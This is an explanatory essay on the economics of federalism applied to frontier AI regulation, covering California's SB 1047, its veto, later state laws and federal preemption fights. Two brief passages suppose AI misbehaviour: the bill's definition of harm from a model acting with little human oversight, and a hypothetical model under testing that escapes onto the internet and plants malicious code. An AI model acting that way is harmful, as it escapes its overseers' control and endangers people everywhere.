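# Should states or the nation regulate frontier AI? The economics of federalism

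## The dispute over SB 1047 and the economic question behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on vast amounts of data, and people use the same model for coding, research, customer service and much else. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

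The current U.S. argument over whether states or the national government should regulate frontier AI took shape in 2024 around California's SB 1047. It continued after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the underlying question of which level of government should set a rule when the rule's effects cross borders and the firms it binds can move.

Very few companies, usually called "developers", train frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number at roughly five. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* counted five to eight covered by the law California eventually passed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and noted that most of the major AI companies operate in California. Newsom often cited a larger figure, 32 of the world's 50 leading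 AI companies, which must include many firms that never train a frontier model. By either count, the firms are concentrated in one state, while the people who use their models or could be harmed by them live everywhere.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed an amended version at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds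 every year. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so a start-up or university that trained a model for less than $100 million would have stayed outside the bill, however capable the model was.

The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

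Under the bill, a developer had to protect a model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The developer chose most of the protocol's content, but had to describe the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed the protocol. It also had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. Afterwards, the developer had to give the state a yearly outside audit and a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours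 of learning of it. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that just crossed the $100 million line, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with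 those of similar developers. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) listed this link between liability and protocol quality among the bill's main benefits, because it gave companies a reason to write protocols that worked. Its worries included the power to seek orders before any harm. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it sorted models by size and cost instead of risk. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that small specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system faced strict standards even for the most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were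 heading. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had accused the bill of going too far and not far enough. Wiener's description is fair, but the two complaints are compatible, because a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and also catch a harmless use of a big one.

Newsom's veto, however, was not an objection to state regulation itself. He rejected the view that California had no role in addressing risks with national security implications, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

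### Whether a state was the right body to act

For others, the problem was jurisdiction, and OpenAI (2024) devoted much of its letter of opposition to it. The company argued that regulation of frontier models had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" rather than through "a patchwork of state laws", meaning differing state rules that one company must meet at the same time. Federal agencies hold the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and states bidding for the same few specialists would spread that expertise thinner. Decisions about releasing models openly also involve export controls and investment rules, which the federal government already handles. OpenAI was content to leave other matters to the states, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants.

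Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in Congress, had a less obvious interest in the outcome than OpenAI did. They recalled that they had fought to protect their state's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act from federal interference. On frontier AI, however, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the federal interest was large enough that state legislatures "should defer". They argued that if California restricted the open release of a dangerous model, a developer could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They also argued that only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries. They doubted the bill on its merits as well. In an earlier letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren had complained that it relied on tests and standards that did not yet exist.

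In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said, "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this," but Congress had not done so and he doubted that it would. He argued that Californians would have no data privacy protection at all if the state had waited for Congress. SB 1047 did not apply where federal law preempted it, and Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted the bill. Anthropic held nearly the same view. It said federal regulation might be best in theory, but it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and did not think Congress would act in time.

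OpenAI, Anthropic and Wiener all said they would prefer a good national law. They disagreed largely about whether Congress would act and what a state should do in the meantime. In February 2024 the technology think tank ITIF, in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, said Wiener was wrong to doubt federal action, and pointed to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute and its work on standards. On legislation, Wiener and Anthropic have been right so far. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills before it. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out.

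Even if Congress were ready to act, it would still be an open question whether one national rule would serve people better than fifty state choices, and whether a state left to itself would pick a rule that was too weak or too strict.

### The assignment question

Economists call this the assignment question. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism*, a paper written for a conference on federal systems, describes it as the question of which jobs each level of government is "best equipped to handle". The question belongs to fiscal federalism, the study of countries where several levels of government pay for and provide public services. The field's usual examples are schools, police and parks, and the taxes that fund them, so its relevance to AI models may not be obvious.

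The theory also applies to regulation because a rule is much like a public service. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, note that almost all models in the field assume that everyone in a jurisdiction gets the same level of a service, though the level can differ between jurisdictions. A safety rule fits that assumption better than most services do, since a law on testing AI models is the same in San Diego as in Sacramento, while schools vary between neighborhoods. Firms may also leave a state that tightens a rule, just as capital may leave a state that taxes it more. Economists applied the theory to regulation well before AI became a concern. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, surveyed environmental regulation and competition between governments together with the older work on taxes and spending, and Agrawal and colleagues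 discuss river pollution in the same section as parks.

A town's own taxpayers usually pay for its parks, but when a state requires a developer to test its AI models, the developer pays first, and many of its customers and shareholders live in other states. A theory that explains why towns build too few parks may therefore not fit AI rules, because states may regulate too much rather than too little.

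A few terms from this literature recur throughout the debate:

- A public good is something that everyone in an area enjoys together, so that one person's benefit takes nothing away from another's. If a testing rule makes an AI-aided attack on the power grid less likely, every household on the grid is safer, including those that have never heard of the rule.
- A spillover is a benefit or cost of one state's rule, or of activity in one state, that falls on people in other states. The openly released model that Lofgren and Eshoo worried about is one: the release happens in one state and the harm may happen in California.
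- Regulatory competition is what happens when states choose rules with an eye to attracting or keeping firms and residents. A governor who drops an audit requirement so that a developer will open an office in the state is taking part in it.
- Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state law on the same matter. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, has a clause that would set aside state laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
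- A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, and a federal ceiling does not. If Congress made a yearly audit the floor, California could still demand two a year; if Congress made it the ceiling, California could not.

Whether federal AI rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules has become one of the main fights in Washington. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for a strong floor that would leave states free to add their own rules. A few months earlier, Roll Call (2026) quoted a critic of the Great American AI Act as saying it would turn the existing state floor "into a federal ceiling".

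### Four positions

The economics of federalism supports at least four positions on who should regulate frontier AI, and people on both sides of the SB 1047 dispute were already drawing on parts of them.

One argument for national rules is that the effects cross state lines. A state that answers only to its own residents has little reason to consider how its rule helps or harms everyone else. Another argument is that developers can move. Each state fears losing them, so it regulates them less strictly than its residents would like. ITIF also warned of such moves, saying that SB 1047 might push companies out of California or abroad, but it took this as a reason to think the bill was too harsh.

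Others would let California lead. Its market is too valuable for developers to give up, so they may follow California's rule everywhere, and other governments may copy the rule. Brookings expects California's current law to work as a national standard for roughly this reason. A final group wants several states to try different rules at once. They argue that nobody yet knows which rules work, and that legislators elsewhere can copy the ones that do.

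These positions differ largely on a factual question, which is how much of a rule's benefits and how much of its costs fall outside the state that adopts it. A state looking after its own residents will regulate too little if mostly the benefits fall outside, and too much if mostly the costs do.

It also matters whether a developer can escape a rule by relocating. The argument from mobility holds only if it can, and the argument for California's leadership holds only if escape is nearly impossible, so at most one of them can be right about any particular rule. Wiener answered that SB 1047 bound every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. If he was right, a developer could avoid the bill only by giving up its California customers, a much bigger sacrifice than moving an office.

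The case for California's leadership also depends on whether other states adopt its rules and keep them as strict. The case for letting states experiment depends on whether they learn from one another's laws, and whether the lessons are worth what it costs a handful of companies to comply with several laws at once.

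## The case for national rules because effects cross state lines

The economic case for national rules starts from a theorem that favors local ones, the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates set out in a 1972 book. Suppose one town wants two parks and its neighbor wants six. If a national government builds four in each, both towns are less happy than if they had chosen for themselves. Oates showed that this holds generally if the national government cannot provide the service more cheaply and one place's choice does not affect people anywhere else. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes his conclusion that, compared with any single uniform level, local choice produces welfare that is "at least as high (and typically higher)."

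The theorem also assumes that the national government treats every place alike and that local governments do what is best for their residents. Oates thought the first assumption realistic because a central agency rarely knows local tastes and costs. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues object that real governments often don't meet the second.

Both of Oates's conditions look doubtful for frontier AI, because building several versions of a model is expensive and the harm it does can spread beyond the developer's state. If the conditions fail, the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer local rules, but it doesn't show that national rules are better. The answer then depends on how large the spillovers are compared with the differences in what people want across states.

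Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, compared local choice with uniform national provision in a model with two regions. Each region benefits from its own spending and from some fraction of its neighbor's. A national government takes this spillover into account but has to provide the same amount in both places, while each region chooses the amount that suits it and ignores the effect on the other. Suppose one region values the service 50 percent more than the other. With one common form of preferences (logarithmic), local choice does better as long as a dollar spent in one region is worth less than about 23 cents of local spending to the other. Above that threshold, uniform national provision does better. The more alike the two regions are, the lower the threshold. Koethenbuerger also found that a growing spillover can sometimes increase the advantage of local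 choice, but only where local choice was already better, so large enough spillovers still favor national provision.

### Oates's three benchmark cases

In later work on pollution, Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, sorted problems by how far their effects travel. Call the emissions in place i eᵢ, the nation's total emissions E, and the quality of the environment in place i Qᵢ. He distinguished three cases:

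- **A national public good: Qᵢ = f(E).** Quality in each place depends only on the national total, so a ton of emissions does the same damage wherever someone releases it. Oates's examples are climate change and the loss of the ozone layer.
- **A local public good: Qᵢ = g(eᵢ).** Quality depends only on what people do in that place. Drinking water and garbage collection come close.
- **Local spillovers: Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).** Quality depends on the whole pattern of emissions, because a ton does different damage in different places. Acid rain and most other air and water pollution work this way.

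A national public good need not affect everyone equally. Climate change, for example, will hurt some regions far more than others, but no region can protect itself by cutting its own emissions, which are a small part of the total. Oates concluded that the central government should therefore set the standard.

For a local public good, he would let each locality set its own standard, and a uniform standard can be costly. He describes a study by Dinan, Cropper and Portney of a federal limit on certain radioactive contaminants in drinking water. Treatment is much cheaper per household in a big water system than in a small one. Households on the smallest systems lost an estimated $650 or more a year from the uniform standard, and only those on the very largest systems gained.

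Local spillovers are the most common case and the hardest to handle. *Downwind and Out* used a model of how particles travel to track emissions from U.S. coal plants, and found that for most plants 50 to 75 percent of emissions had left the state within 12 hours. A state that ignores what happens downwind will permit too much pollution. But a uniform national standard is also wrong, because a plant upwind of a large city should cut its emissions more than a plant upwind of the ocean. Oates thought some central intervention was the natural response but was unsure what form it should take.

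### How much safety one state would choose

To say that a state does "too little", we need a standard for the right amount. Economists use the Samuelson condition, named after Paul Samuelson. Everyone benefits from a public good at once, so the value of one more unit is the sum of its value to each person. A government should keep adding units until that sum falls to the cost of the next unit.

Let q be the amount of safety that a rule produces. Suppose the next unit of safety costs 6 and is worth 100 − q to the nation as a whole, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The Samuelson condition sets this value equal to the cost, 100 − q = 6, so the best level for the nation is q = 94.

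If one state decides alone, it receives 12 percent of the benefit, roughly California's share of the U.S. population, but pays the whole cost. It stops adding safety where 0.12 × (100 − q) = 6, which gives q = 50. Another unit of safety would cost 6 and be worth 50 to the country, but the state would receive only 6 of that 50, so it has no reason to add more.

Smaller states would choose less. A state with 9 percent of the benefit would choose about 33, and a state with less than 6 percent would choose nothing, because even the first unit would cost it more than it gained. Because every state shares in what California provides, a state that wanted only 33 has no reason to add to California's 50. In this example, fifty states acting separately therefore produce exactly what California produces alone.

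The example also bears on Wiener's argument that a state should act while Congress does nothing. Net benefits are 4,418 at the national optimum and 3,450, or 78 percent as much, at California's choice of 50. Of that 3,450, California gains only 150 and the other states gain 3,300. In this example, then, a single state's rule is a poor substitute for a national one but much better than no rule. That conclusion assumes that the state bears the cost of its own rule, which critics of state AI laws deny.

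### Which AI harms fit which case

Protection against engineered pandemics is the clearest example of a national public good. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, a family in Ohio faces the same risk whether the model's developer is in San Francisco or Austin. Ohio's legislature can't lower that risk much by regulating activity within Ohio. Kevin Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that AI had made bioweapons easier to build while defenses had fallen behind. He concluded that only the national government should regulate frontier models.

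Cyberattacks are more complicated because both the attacker's tools and the victim's defenses matter. On the attacker's side, they resemble pandemics because distance hardly matters. Suppose a model that a California developer is testing gets onto the open internet and plants malicious code in software that businesses everywhere use. Everyone who maintains or uses that software is at risk, wherever they live.

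The harm in this example would also occur before the model went on sale, so a state could not prevent it just by controlling which AI products its residents may use. To protect its residents, the state would need some say over how companies elsewhere build and test their models.

Cyberdefense is more local. A state can require its water utilities and hospitals to fix known security flaws, and most of the benefit stays in the state. Some of the benefit reaches other states, because a failure at one utility can spread through a shared power grid. Cyberdefense therefore has local spillovers, and states can reasonably handle it with some federal help.

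Many everyday harms from AI are almost entirely local. If a chatbot misinforms a tenant about eviction law, or a landlord's screening software rejects good applicants, the victim usually lives in the same state as the person who used the software. States already have consumer protection and discrimination laws for such cases, and preferences about them vary from state to state. Even strong supporters of national rules would leave much of this to the states. Frazier considers the development of frontier models a national matter and their use within a state a local one.

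That line is sensible, but it works better for classifying rules than for classifying harms. The same model can help a terrorist and mislead a tenant. If a state tries to protect the tenant by telling the developer how to train the model, the rule affects every other state, even though the harm is local.

The "critical harms" in SB 1047 were mostly things like pandemics and cyberattacks, so Oates's scheme would make the national government responsible for most of what the bill covered. It would also assign the underlying research to the national government. Oates pointed out that knowledge about damage and how to control it is useful everywhere, so states will spend too little on producing it. Methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon are a good example of such knowledge.

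He was less impressed by the argument that states lack the expertise to regulate, since a central agency can share what it knows with them. That reply is only partly convincing for AI, because the federal government can share a test method with fifty states fairly easily but would find it harder to share classified intelligence. Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited such intelligence as a reason to keep the regulation of frontier models federal.

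### A test from air pollution

Nobody has measured spillovers from AI rules the way economists have measured them for pollution. The closest thing to a test of the theory is *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010), which examines whether states or the nation would do better at controlling air pollution from U.S. power plants. It compares the losses when states ignore their neighbors with the losses when the nation ignores local differences.

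Banzhaf and Chupp combined two models. The first simulated the electricity industry to show how much sulfur dioxide each of 45 states would cut at a given price per ton, and what the cuts would cost. The second traced each state's pollution to where it landed, estimated the deaths and illnesses it caused there, and put a dollar value on them. They then compared three policies. In the ideal one, each state's price per ton equaled the full national damage from a ton of its pollution. In the second, each state counted only the damage to its own residents. In the third, all states had the same price.

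| Policy for sulfur dioxide | Net benefit over no control | Share of ideal benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal price for each state | $59.7 billion | none |
| Each state serves its own residents | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| One national price | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

For nitrogen oxides the gap was wider still, with losses of 76.2 percent under state control and 2.32 percent under a uniform price.

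Spillovers were so costly because, on average, only 16 percent of the benefit from a state's cuts stayed in the state. The low cost of uniformity is more surprising, because the states differed so much. A ton of sulfur dioxide from Maine did $1,091 of damage, while a ton from California did $6,199, so the single price of $3,912 was much too high for some states and much too low for others.

The shape of the cost curve explains this. The first cuts in pollution are cheap, and the last ones are extremely expensive. A state that sets its price far too low leaves many cheap cuts undone. A national price that is somewhat wrong falls on the steep part of the curve, where even a large error in the price barely changes how much plants cut. Banzhaf and Chupp (2012) stated this as a general result in the published version of the study, *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities*, and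 noted that a curve bending the other way would favor the states.

AI safety plausibly has a similar cost curve. Basic tests and ordinary security cost little compared with training a frontier model, while protecting a model against a determined foreign government could be very expensive. But this is a guess, and no one has estimated the curve.

In the pollution study, California kept 80.3 percent of the benefit of its own cuts, because most of the people who breathe its pollution live there and the land downwind is nearly empty. Acting selfishly, it made 99.9 percent of the ideal cut. AI risks are not local in this way. If everyone in the country faces the same risk, California keeps about 12 percent of the benefit of reducing it, slightly less than the average state kept in the pollution study. California's good record on clean air is therefore weak evidence that its self-interest would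 lead it to the right AI rules.

The study assumed that states ignore harm to outsiders, and there is some evidence that they do. Banzhaf and Chupp cite work by Helland and Whitford, who found that large polluting plants tend to be in counties on state borders. In a study of endangered species spending that Oates describes, states spent less, relative to the federal government, on animals that need a large habitat.

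The assumption about the national government is harder to defend. Banzhaf and Chupp acknowledged that they might be committing a "nirvana fallacy", since they compared selfish states with a federal government that picks the best possible price. The actual federal government had not done that in the 40 years since the Clean Air Act of 1970. Permits to emit sulfur dioxide had recently traded at $100 to $1,600 a ton, below the $3,912 that the study recommends. Their results show what a good national rule could achieve, but provide little evidence about whether Congress would pass one. Other economists, including Besley and Coate, have built models in which national legislators have interests of their own.

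### When the costs cross state lines

Critics of state AI laws also cite spillovers, but they mean a rule's costs rather than its benefits. At a House hearing in September 2025, Thierer said Congress should preempt state rules on frontier models because they "would have extraterritorial spillover effects" and because their costs "would outweigh any local benefits". Economists would call this cost exporting, which happens when a state sets a rule whose costs fall mostly on people outside the state.

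Kristian Stout's *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (2025) argues that state AI rules often end up "regulating conduct that occurs in other states or imposing compliance costs on interstate commerce". In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic, responded to the idea that states are laboratories for policy: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example was a California privacy rule on automated decisions, but his argument also applies to frontier AI laws.

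Frazier gave the fullest account of how one state's AI rules impose costs on people in other states. He contrasted AI with pork, because the Supreme Court has allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A producer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, and the pork is the same. But an AI developer can't afford a separate training run for each state. If it changes how it trains a model to satisfy California, people in Texas, who can't vote in California, get the changed model too, perhaps later or at a higher price. "Non-residents of those states will bear considerable costs as a result," Frazier said.

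Part of Frazier's case is constitutional and draws on "collective action federalism", a theory by the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel. They read the list of Congress's powers in the Constitution as a list of problems that states cannot solve by acting separately. The theory is close to Oates's economics, and it is a good argument that Congress has the power to regulate frontier AI. Frazier goes further and says that states may not regulate it, even if Congress does nothing. That doesn't follow from the economics, because when Congress has not acted, the alternative to a state's rule is no rule, and the state's rule may well be better.

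The argument about benefits and the argument about costs both support national rules, but they predict opposite mistakes. States regulate too little if mostly the benefits leave the state, and too much if mostly the costs do. In the worked example, California chose 50 because it bore the whole cost. If its residents bore only 12 percent of the cost, it would choose 94, the level the nation wants, and if they bore less than that, it would go beyond 94. The outcome depends on the shares of the benefits and costs that stay in the state, which a later section tries to estimate.

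The two arguments also call for different federal laws. Congress should set a floor on regulation if states do too little and a ceiling if they do too much. Stout's proposal fits only the argument about costs. He defended a moratorium on state AI rules while federal agencies study the technology, and wrote that existential risks from AI are more appropriate for Congress than for the states. But a moratorium without a federal safety rule leaves the risks that cross state lines less regulated than before.

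Critics disagree about how far California's AI rules reach. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed after the SB 1047 veto, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar thought the same provisions could have been a net positive in a federal law, but objected that a state cannot compel developers beyond its borders. Thierer's complaint is nearly the reverse, that California's rules reach everyone. Both could be right about different companies, since a state has much more power over a developer that sells there than over one that doesn't. Some critics make both objections, but they are hard to sustain together for the same company, which can't be both beyond a rule's reach and oppressed by it.

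The laws that states have passed don't fit the argument about benefits well. In the worked example, a state with less than 6 percent of the benefit does nothing. New York has slightly under 6 percent of the U.S. population and Illinois under 4 percent, yet both have frontier AI laws. Perhaps their legislators care about people in other states, or want credit for acting on a subject that worries voters. Or perhaps their states pay very little of the cost, as Thierer and Frazier claim. We can't tell which from the laws alone, and we can't conclude from them that the rules are too strict.

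### Could states correct the spillovers themselves?

Economists often prefer other remedies for spillovers to national rules. The standard proposal is a matching grant, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as the central government paying part of the cost of a local service, and a larger part when more of the benefit spills over. In the worked example, California keeps 12 percent of the benefit, so the federal government would pay 88 percent of the cost. Each unit of safety would then cost California 0.72 instead of 6, and the state would choose 94 units without being ordered to.

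Federal grants to states work well for parks and roads, which governments pay for. A rule on frontier AI costs the state budget very little, because developers do the testing and bear most of the expense. A grant to the state would not reach them, and a federal subsidy for developers' safety work would be a different policy that does not obviously need the states. Oates doubted that such subsidies were likely even for pollution. A grant also can't help if the problem is cost exporting, since it would encourage a state that already regulates too much to regulate more.

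Agrawal and colleagues describe a few models in which no central action is necessary, but they regard these results as exceptions. In one, by Wellisch, communities voluntarily pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and the payments happen to correct the spillovers too. Wellisch's result seems especially unlikely for AI. Nobody can escape a pandemic risk by moving to another state if the risk is the same in every state, so states have less reason to make the payments.

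Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that political parties can also give state politicians a reason to consider people elsewhere, if national party leaders control who runs for state office. Using data on schools and health in 135 countries over 30 years, they found evidence that elected local governments work best with centralized parties. The United States has elected state and local governments, but voters pick candidates in primaries, and many scholars consider its parties decentralized. A governor with national ambitions may still worry about voters in other states, but such ambitions are a weak basis for safety policy.

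The remaining possibility is that states bargain. If California moved from 50 to 94 in the worked example, it would lose about 116 and the other states would gain about 1,084, so they could pay California several times its loss and still be much better off.

Oates explained why such deals are difficult. When pollution flows both ways, as between states around a lake, each state can offer to cut its own pollution in return for cuts by the others. When it flows one way, as down a river, the state downstream has nothing to offer but money. Frontier AI is more like the river case, because few states have a developer to regulate. Each of the other 49 states would also prefer that the rest pay, since it would be just as safe whoever paid.

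Agreements among states have a mixed record in environmental policy. Four states and the federal government set up a commission for the Delaware River in 1961, but the members never set aside their own local interests. An agreement on the Chesapeake Bay went better, and Oates saw real improvement in the water. In 1990 Congress created a group of northeastern states to deal with ozone, but the group turned out to be too small. Some of the cheapest emissions cuts were in states outside it, at less than a tenth of the cost, so a larger group had to take over. For a pandemic or a major cyberattack, the right group would include every state. An agreement among all the states seems to offer nothing that an act of Congress would not, except that it might be possible when Congress is deadlocked.

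### Harms that cross national borders

If spillovers make a state too small to regulate frontier AI, they seem to make the United States too small as well. A pandemic would cross national borders, and models from other countries can harm Americans. Oates accepted this for climate change and the ozone layer, which he said require a global solution.

The national government also undercounts the benefits of safety, since Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people, but it undercounts them less than a state does. If everyone in the world benefited equally from safety and the United States paid for it, the best q for the world in the worked example would be about 99.8. The United States would choose 94, and California 50, so moving the decision from the state to the nation closes most of the gap. The exact figures depend on the assumption that benefits run out at 100, but a larger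 jurisdiction will count more of the benefit under any such assumption. The national government can also make treaties, which Lofgren and Eshoo gave as a reason for states to defer on SB 1047.

Global spillovers weaken the case for a federal ceiling on state safety standards. A government that answers only to Americans will tend to undervalue the safety of people in other countries, so its standard may be too low for the world as a whole. If a state sets a stricter standard and its own residents pay for it, people abroad benefit and nobody in other states is worse off. The argument for stopping that state would have to be based on the costs it imposes on other Americans.

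## The case for national rules because developers can move

Competition for companies could lead states to regulate too weakly even when harm stays inside their borders, a case the argument from spillovers does not cover. If a chatbot gives Ohio tenants bad legal advice, Ohio's legislature has good reason to take that harm seriously, but it may also want the chatbot's developer to open an office in Columbus. If every state loosens its rules to attract the same companies, all of them could end up with weaker rules than their residents want and no more companies than they would have had anyway. Lawyers and economists call this a race to the bottom. This and spillovers are the two usual justifications for federal environmental law.

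### Why competition between governments can work

An early and influential theory of competition between governments was optimistic. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, started from the problem that people have no reason to admit how much they value a public good if the government will tax them accordingly. He argued that people reveal how much they value local services by choosing where to live. A couple with children picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks a town with a municipal course. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer each person gets to what they want.

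Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, and live on dividends, so they don't need to live near a job. He also assumed many towns, no spillovers between them, and an ideal size that each town tries to reach and then keep. He thought his argument applied less well to states than to towns. It barely applies to frontier AI, since few people would leave California over a law on model testing.

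In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab considered mobile investment instead of mobile people. In their model, each state has a fixed group of workers, and capital goes wherever it earns the most after tax. More capital makes workers more productive, which raises their wages. Each state votes on a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts capital and raises wages, but residents breathe dirtier air.

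They found that each state makes the choices that are best for the country. It taxes capital only enough to cover the services firms use, and it tightens the pollution limit until slightly cleaner air is worth exactly the wages residents give up for it. Investors can earn the same return elsewhere, so a state can't make them pay for its rules. Its residents bear the whole cost through lower wages and get the whole benefit.

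The result depends on several conditions:

- Each state is too small to affect the return that investors earn nationally, and no state sets its rules with a particular rival in mind.
- States can tax their residents directly, so they don't need to make money from the firms they attract.
- Many competing firms make the same product, and large firms have no cost advantage over small ones.
- A state's residents have the same tastes and skills, they stay where they are, and their government does what they want.
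- Pollution stays in the state that permits it.

### When a state profits from the firms it attracts

Real states often can't meet the condition about taxes. In a 1986 model by George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, states can pay for public services only by taxing capital, which leaves when the tax goes up. Wilson, in *Theories of Tax Competition*, a 1999 survey, used this as his basic model. A state in it stops adding to public services when

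MB = MC / (1 − τε)

Here MB is the benefit of a little more public service and MC is its cost. τ is the tax's share of the total cost of capital, and ε is the percentage of capital that leaves when that cost rises by 1 percent. If τ is one fifth and ε is 1, the state turns down any service that returns less than $1.25 for each dollar spent. The capital that leaves goes to other states, which collect tax on it, but the state that raised its tax ignores their gain. If all the states raised their taxes together, owners would have no reason to move their capital.

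The same thing can happen with rules. Let f be output per worker, k capital per worker, e the pollution per worker that the state permits, and t the tax on capital beyond the cost of services. In Oates and Schwab's model, allowing slightly more pollution changes residents' income by

∂f/∂e + t × dk/de

The first term is the extra output from the looser rule, which is a real gain to the country. The second is tax revenue from capital that the looser rule attracts from other states. If t is zero, only the real gain remains, and the state weighs it correctly against the harm. If t is positive, the state has another reason to loosen the rule. Suppose a looser rule attracts $500 million of investment, on which the state makes a 2 percent profit each year. The state gains $10 million a year at other states' expense, so it will accept up to $10 million more harm a year than it should.

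If t is negative, the error is in the opposite direction. A state that subsidizes firms loses money on each new arrival, so it has a reason to set overly strict rules to keep some of them out.

None of this shows how large the distortion is. Oates cites an estimate by Ian Parry, who simulated tax competition among governments that serve their residents and found losses typically below 3 percent of revenue. Parry modeled taxes, so his result is only weak evidence about competition over rules.

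Even a sizable distortion might be worth accepting if states differ enough in what they want. *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation* (Brueckner, 2004) simulates an economy with two equally large groups, one of which wants more public services than the other. Under local control, each group has its own community and chooses its level of services, as Tiebout imagined, but the communities also compete for capital. In the simulation, national provision is better when the groups want the same thing, because local control then brings competition without any benefit from variety. Local control is better when the groups differ a lot and capital is slow to leave, but if capital leaves easily enough, national provision is better however much they differ.

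People in different states probably want fairly similar protection against AI catastrophes. That strengthens the case for national rules if developers can move easily, though Brueckner's model covers spending rather than regulation.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how two states can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. A developer choosing between them would bring 10 in wages and taxes to a state that hosted all its operations. If both states have the same rule, the developer splits its operations evenly and each state gets 5. If only one state is lax, the developer puts everything there. A strict rule is worth 4 to a state's residents whether or not the developer comes, because it also protects them from other companies.

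The table shows what one state gets from each choice, first for this developer and then for a developer worth only 6.

| This state's choice | Other state is strict | Other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer worth 10: strict | 9 | 4 |
| Developer worth 10: lax | 10 | 5 |
| Developer worth 6: strict | 7 | 4 |
| Developer worth 6: lax | 6 | 3 |

With a developer worth 10, each state does better by being lax, whatever the other state does. Both therefore become lax and get 5 each, although they would have got 9 each if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A federal floor would help both states here, and both might well ask Congress for one.

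With a developer worth 6, each state does better by being strict, whatever the other does, so both stay strict and get 7, even though the developer is just as mobile as before. In either game, a state that goes lax gains half of the developer's value and loses 4, so the states race only if the developer is worth more than 8. To show that states will race, we therefore need to know how much they gain from hosting a developer and how much their residents value the rule, as well as whether developers can move.

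State officials act on what they believe a developer is worth to their state. If a governor overestimates what a developer would bring, or how much it cares about the rule, states may compete to weaken their rules even when the gain is not worth it.

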